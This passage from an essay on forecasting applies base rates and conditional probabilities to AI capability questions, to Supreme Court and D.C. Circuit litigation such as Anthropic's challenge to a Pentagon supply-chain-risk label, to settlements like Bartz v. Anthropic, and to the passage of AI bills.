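- **Quality.** A research organisation sets 20 tasks from its own recent work, written after the model's release. Will graders who don't know who produced each answer find that the model meets the standard for employees on at least 15?
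- **Judgement.** Given the raw results of 20 finished studies, will the model pick the same main finding as a panel of senior staff in at least 15?
- **Cost.** Will the computing bill, plus the time staff spend checking the work, come to less than an analyst's pay for the same tasks?

Fresh tasks ensure that the model hasn't already seen the answers, and a new set each year makes saturation less likely. The rules should also name a second organisation to run the test if the first one stops.

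The combined question could resolve "yes" only if all three parts do. Suppose a forecaster gives quality 60%, judgement 40% and cost 50%. Multiplying these gives 12%, but that assumes the three are unrelated, and a model that passes on quality is more likely to pass on judgement. The forecaster should instead estimate how likely judgement is if quality succeeds (say 60%) and how likely cost is if both do (say 80%). The answer is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 29%. It cannot be higher than 40%, the chance of the least likely part.

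If two out of three were enough, the same forecaster might say about 50%, so the organisers have to fix the rule before anyone forecasts. They should also ask the original vague question. If the forecaster's direct answer is 10% and the parts give 29%, the estimates for the parts may be too high. Or the list may leave out something the forecaster has in mind, such as persuading a sceptical client, which could become a fourth question.

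## Do the lessons hold for AI law and policy?

Court cases about AI go before the same judges, under the same procedures, as the cases in the contests, so the base rates from court forecasting apply to them directly, as long as the forecaster picks the right one. Bills and regulations are harder to forecast because they lack the fixed steps that make court rates stable.

### What a petition is worth

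A company that loses an AI case in a federal appeals court can win at the Supreme Court only if the Court takes the case and then reverses the ruling. By Supreme Court Report's base rate, the Court takes 4.1% of paid petitions, and it reverses in about 71% of the cases it decides. Multiplying the two gives the company about a 2.9% chance. Someone who considered only the reversal rate would put that chance about 24 times too high.

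The short orders that vacate a ruling without argument add a point or two to the company's chances.

The 4.1% figure is fairly stable. Feldman, in *Why the Supreme Court agrees to hear some cases and not others*, examined more than 12,300 paid petitions filed from 2017 to 2024. The Court usually granted around 4.5% of them, though the share fell to 3.5% in 2021 and passed 5% in 2019 and 2024.

The best reason to move away from this rate is who filed the petition. The Court granted, or sent back for reconsideration, 62.5% of the federal government's petitions under President Obama and 59.4% in the first part of President Trump's first term, according to Empirical SCOTUS's *Comparing Cert Stage OSG Efforts Under Obama and Trump* (2019). The Trump figure matches 19 petitions out of 32, so it is rough, but no plausible error would bring it near 4%. Government lawyers seek review in only a small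 share of the cases they lose, so their petitions are a selected group. In September 2026, seven of the ten pending petitions that Supreme Court Report rated most likely to succeed came from the federal government, with estimated chances of 59% to 75%.

Other signals appear later, such as when the justices postpone a petition to another private conference, which lawyers call relisting. Feldman found that the Court granted 1% of petitions it never relisted and 36% of those it relisted three or four times, with a lower rate for those relisted more often. The Court also granted petitions more often when outside groups filed briefs in support and when specialists in Supreme Court work represented the parties. The increase was larger when the specialist represented the side opposing review than when the specialist represented the petitioner. Hiring a specialist to oppose review probably doesn't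 cause much of that increase, since a company is more likely to pay for one when it fears that the Court will take the case. Forecasters can still use the signal, but it isn't good evidence about whether a litigant should hire a specialist.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows how much a forecast depends on choosing the right group of past cases. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its AI model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. When the company refused to relax those terms, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that the department would label it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had acted under two laws.

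In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and that Hegseth's action was "arbitrary and capricious" (Xinhua, *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful*, 2026). Her order permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

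Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk, because restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. He also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department had acted over a contract term and not over the company's support for AI regulation.

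The courts reached opposite results, but both rulings can stand because each concerned a different designation. A forecasting question asking whether "the courts" would uphold the label would have had no clear answer.

Observers disagreed about how the Washington case would be decided. Before the oral argument in May, Law & Crime described two of the three judges, Katsas and Neomi Rao, as "reliably deferential to the executive branch". After the argument, Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* reported that the panel seemed likely to rule against the Pentagon, while the headline of Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) suggested the opposite. As with the phone-location case at the Supreme Court, at least one experienced listener misjudged who would win.

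Before the argument, the judges' identities and their earlier ruling in the case pointed to the right outcome. In April, the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, citing the risk of managing military procurement from the bench during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A forecaster who relied on ideology alone might still have missed the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, a Republican appointee who had been the most receptive to the government on another recent panel.

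### Will the full court step in?

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by mid-November.

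According to the D.C. Circuit's handbook, parties often petition for rehearing by the full court but judges rarely grant it, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* noted in 2020. A forecaster who used all such petitions as the comparison would therefore give Anthropic a few per cent chance of a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, instead used three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive, and concluded that a rehearing was likely.

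Recent orders support Morse:

- The full court agreed to rehear a case about the firing of more than 1,400 workers at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after a divided panel had sided with the government, according to Mealey's *En Banc Rehearing Granted After Split D.C. Circuit Rules* (2026).
- It did the same in a case about the deportation of Venezuelan men, as Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Grants En Banc Rehearing In Deportation Class Case* (2026) reported.
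- It turned the government down when the government was the one asking, in a December 2025 case about discovery from the cost-cutting office DOGE and a July 2026 case about limits on asylum.

The pattern arises because a three-judge panel can easily lean the other way from the court as a whole. A rehearing needs the votes of a majority of the eligible judges, and panels are drawn by lot from the same pool. Democratic presidents had appointed seven of the eleven judges who took part in the D.C. Circuit's *In re* (2026), the order in the deportation case.

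Morse's forecast still rests on a handful of cases that people remember because the full court stepped in. Refusals attract less attention. Suppose a forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, a common way to avoid overreacting to small samples. Three rehearings in three cases then give 4/5, or 80%. If there were also five unreported refusals, the same method gives 4/10, or 40%. Rates from before 2025 don't help much either. Notice & Comment reports that full-court review of emergency rulings by small panels was extremely rare until the current administration, and the court has since done it in several cases.

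About even odds seems a reasonable forecast, well above the general rate but below what the famous cases suggest. The court's silence so far shouldn't lower it, because the rehearing order came about four months after the panel's ruling in the Bureau case and about two months after in the deportation case.

### From one petition to a final winner

The figures below extend the forecast to the end of the case. Apart from the 71% reversal rate, they are illustrative. They are based on an assumed 50% chance that the full court rehears the case and a 75% chance that Anthropic then wins, since courts seldom rehear a case just to agree with the panel. They are also based on an assumed 80% chance that the loser petitions the Supreme Court, and a 60% chance that the justices take the case if the government petitions, or 25% if Anthropic does.

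| Result in the D.C. Circuit | Chance | Chance the Supreme Court then hears the case | Chance Anthropic wins in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full court rules for Anthropic | 37.5% | 18% | 25% |
| Government's win stands | 62.5% | 12.5% | 9% |
| Total | 100% | 30.5% | 34% |

The last two columns are shares of all possible outcomes, so they can be added together. The 25% for Anthropic's own petition is six times the base rate. The case is nationally important and many supporters filed briefs, including 149 former judges, which justifies a large increase. But one common ground for review, a disagreement between appeals courts, is missing for this procurement law because Congress sent all challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, could still disagree with the D.C. Circuit on the free-speech question.

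The always-reverse rule predicts that the petitioner will win, so it can't predict a winner here until someone files a petition. If the government loses and the justices take its appeal, the rule predicts that Anthropic will lose.

Anthropic's overall chance of winning is also sensitive to the first guess, the chance of rehearing. It rises to 45% if that guess is 80% and falls to 18% if it is 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from this step, which the Supreme Court contests never covered.

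### Cases that settle

The table leaves out the possibility that the two sides settle. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 why that matters for anyone who learns from court rulings. Suppose a plaintiff sues for $1 million and a trial would cost each side $100,000. A plaintiff who expects to win with probability p will accept anything above p × $1 million − $100,000. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at q will pay anything up to q × $1 million + $100,000. They can agree unless p is more than 20 percentage points higher than q.

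When the law and facts clearly favour one side, the two lawyers might put its chance of winning at 95% and 88%, and the case settles. In a close case, one might put the plaintiff's chance at 65% and the other at 35%, so they go to trial. Judges therefore see mostly close cases, and Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of them, whatever the legal standard.

That prediction assumes that both sides have equal stakes and forecast equally well. It is also hard to test because, as Stiglitz points out, plaintiffs would win 50% of trials whether every case was a toss-up or half were sure wins and half sure losses. Stiglitz used a model's forecasts to distinguish these possibilities for OT2024, and most of the predicted chances of reversal were a little above 50%. This largely supports the theory, once we account for the fact that the justices choose their own cases.

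In copyright cases against AI companies, the stakes can be so unequal that a defendant may pay a great deal to settle even if it thinks it would probably win. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books the company had used to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training itself was fair use, and so needed no permission, but let the claim over pirated copies go to trial. Anthropic settled that summer for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages could in theory have reached $72 billion.

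Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the fair-use ruling in that case. A question such as "Will the authors win at trial?" had no answer, and a tally of AI copyright judgments leaves out the settlement, one of the largest payments. If four in five suits of some kind settle, a forecaster who gives the plaintiffs a 50% chance of winning a case that the court decides should give 10% to "a court will rule for the plaintiffs by the end of the case". Question writers can avoid this problem by listing settlement as a separate outcome.

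### From bill to law

Most bills fail. In the 2023–24 Congress, fewer than 300 of the more than 15,000 bills introduced became law, or under 2%. State legislatures pass a much larger share. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025, out of more than 1,000 proposed, or roughly one in ten. The exact share depends on whether the count includes bills that mention AI only in passing.

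These rates are harder to interpret than the 4.1% for petitions. Congress often passes a policy by adding it to a larger bill, so the bill that first proposed the policy counts as a failure even though the policy became law. The odds also change at every stage. California's SB 1047, which would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models, passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom signs more than four in five of the bills that reach him, so the base rate then strongly favoured the bill, but he vetoed it in September.

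An 80% forecast that Newsom would sign SB 1047 would have had a Brier score of 0.64. There were good reasons to forecast lower, since large AI companies and prominent Democrats opposed the bill and Newsom had said publicly that it might have a chilling effect on the industry. Most of the thousand or so other bills on his desk were uncontroversial, so they were a poor comparison. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator. The question "Will California have a safety law for the most advanced AI by the end of 2025?" therefore resolved "yes", even though "Will SB 1047 become law?" had resolved "no".

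### Moving deadlines and moving texts

The Supreme Court nearly always decides an argued case by early July, and the question it agreed to answer rarely changes much, but legislators can rewrite a bill the night before a vote. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senators changed that provision to a condition on federal broadband money, and two of them then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions. That deal collapsed within about a day, and on 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

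The lopsided vote makes the result look more predictable than it was, because that same week a version of the ban had seemed to have a chance of passing. A forecaster had to estimate both whether the Senate would pass a ban and which version it would be. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, so someone who had forecast only the bill would have missed that the policy continued through executive action.

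In the European Union, "no change" was hard to define. The AI Act, passed in 2024, scheduled most of its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases to August 2028. If legislators did nothing, the rules would take effect on schedule. A forecaster who predicted inaction because most proposals stall would therefore have been predicting a major change for companies. It helps to ask which outcome requires action, and how many bodies have to agree before the deadline.

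Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. A published 80% chance that a bill will pass may bring in donors and lobbyists who would have ignored a 10% chance, and the bill may fail as a result. Litigants react too, and forecasts raised settlement rates in Mexico's labour court. But the justices have little reason to change a vote because a website predicted it.

Crowd forecasting has tried to address this by asking about things that are easier to measure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened a forecasting site called Foretell in 2020, which later became INFER and then moved to the research organisation RAND. The site broke broad questions about technology and security into indicators, such as government spending on AI contracts. Spending tends to follow a trend, so a good record on spending figures is weak evidence that the same crowd can forecast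 a veto. A fair test would score forecasts about bills separately and compare them with the pass rate for bills at the same stage. With only a few major AI bills a year, it would take a long time to tell skill from luck.

Even a good estimate of how often bills pass goes out of date after an election. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, so the committee chairs who decide which AI bills get a vote will change. The rate at which AI bills passed in 2025 and 2026 is therefore a weaker guide to 2027 than one court term's reversal rate is to the next. But President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. A forecaster might reasonably put a much higher probability than before on the House passing an AI safety bill, but raise the probability of it becoming law by much less.
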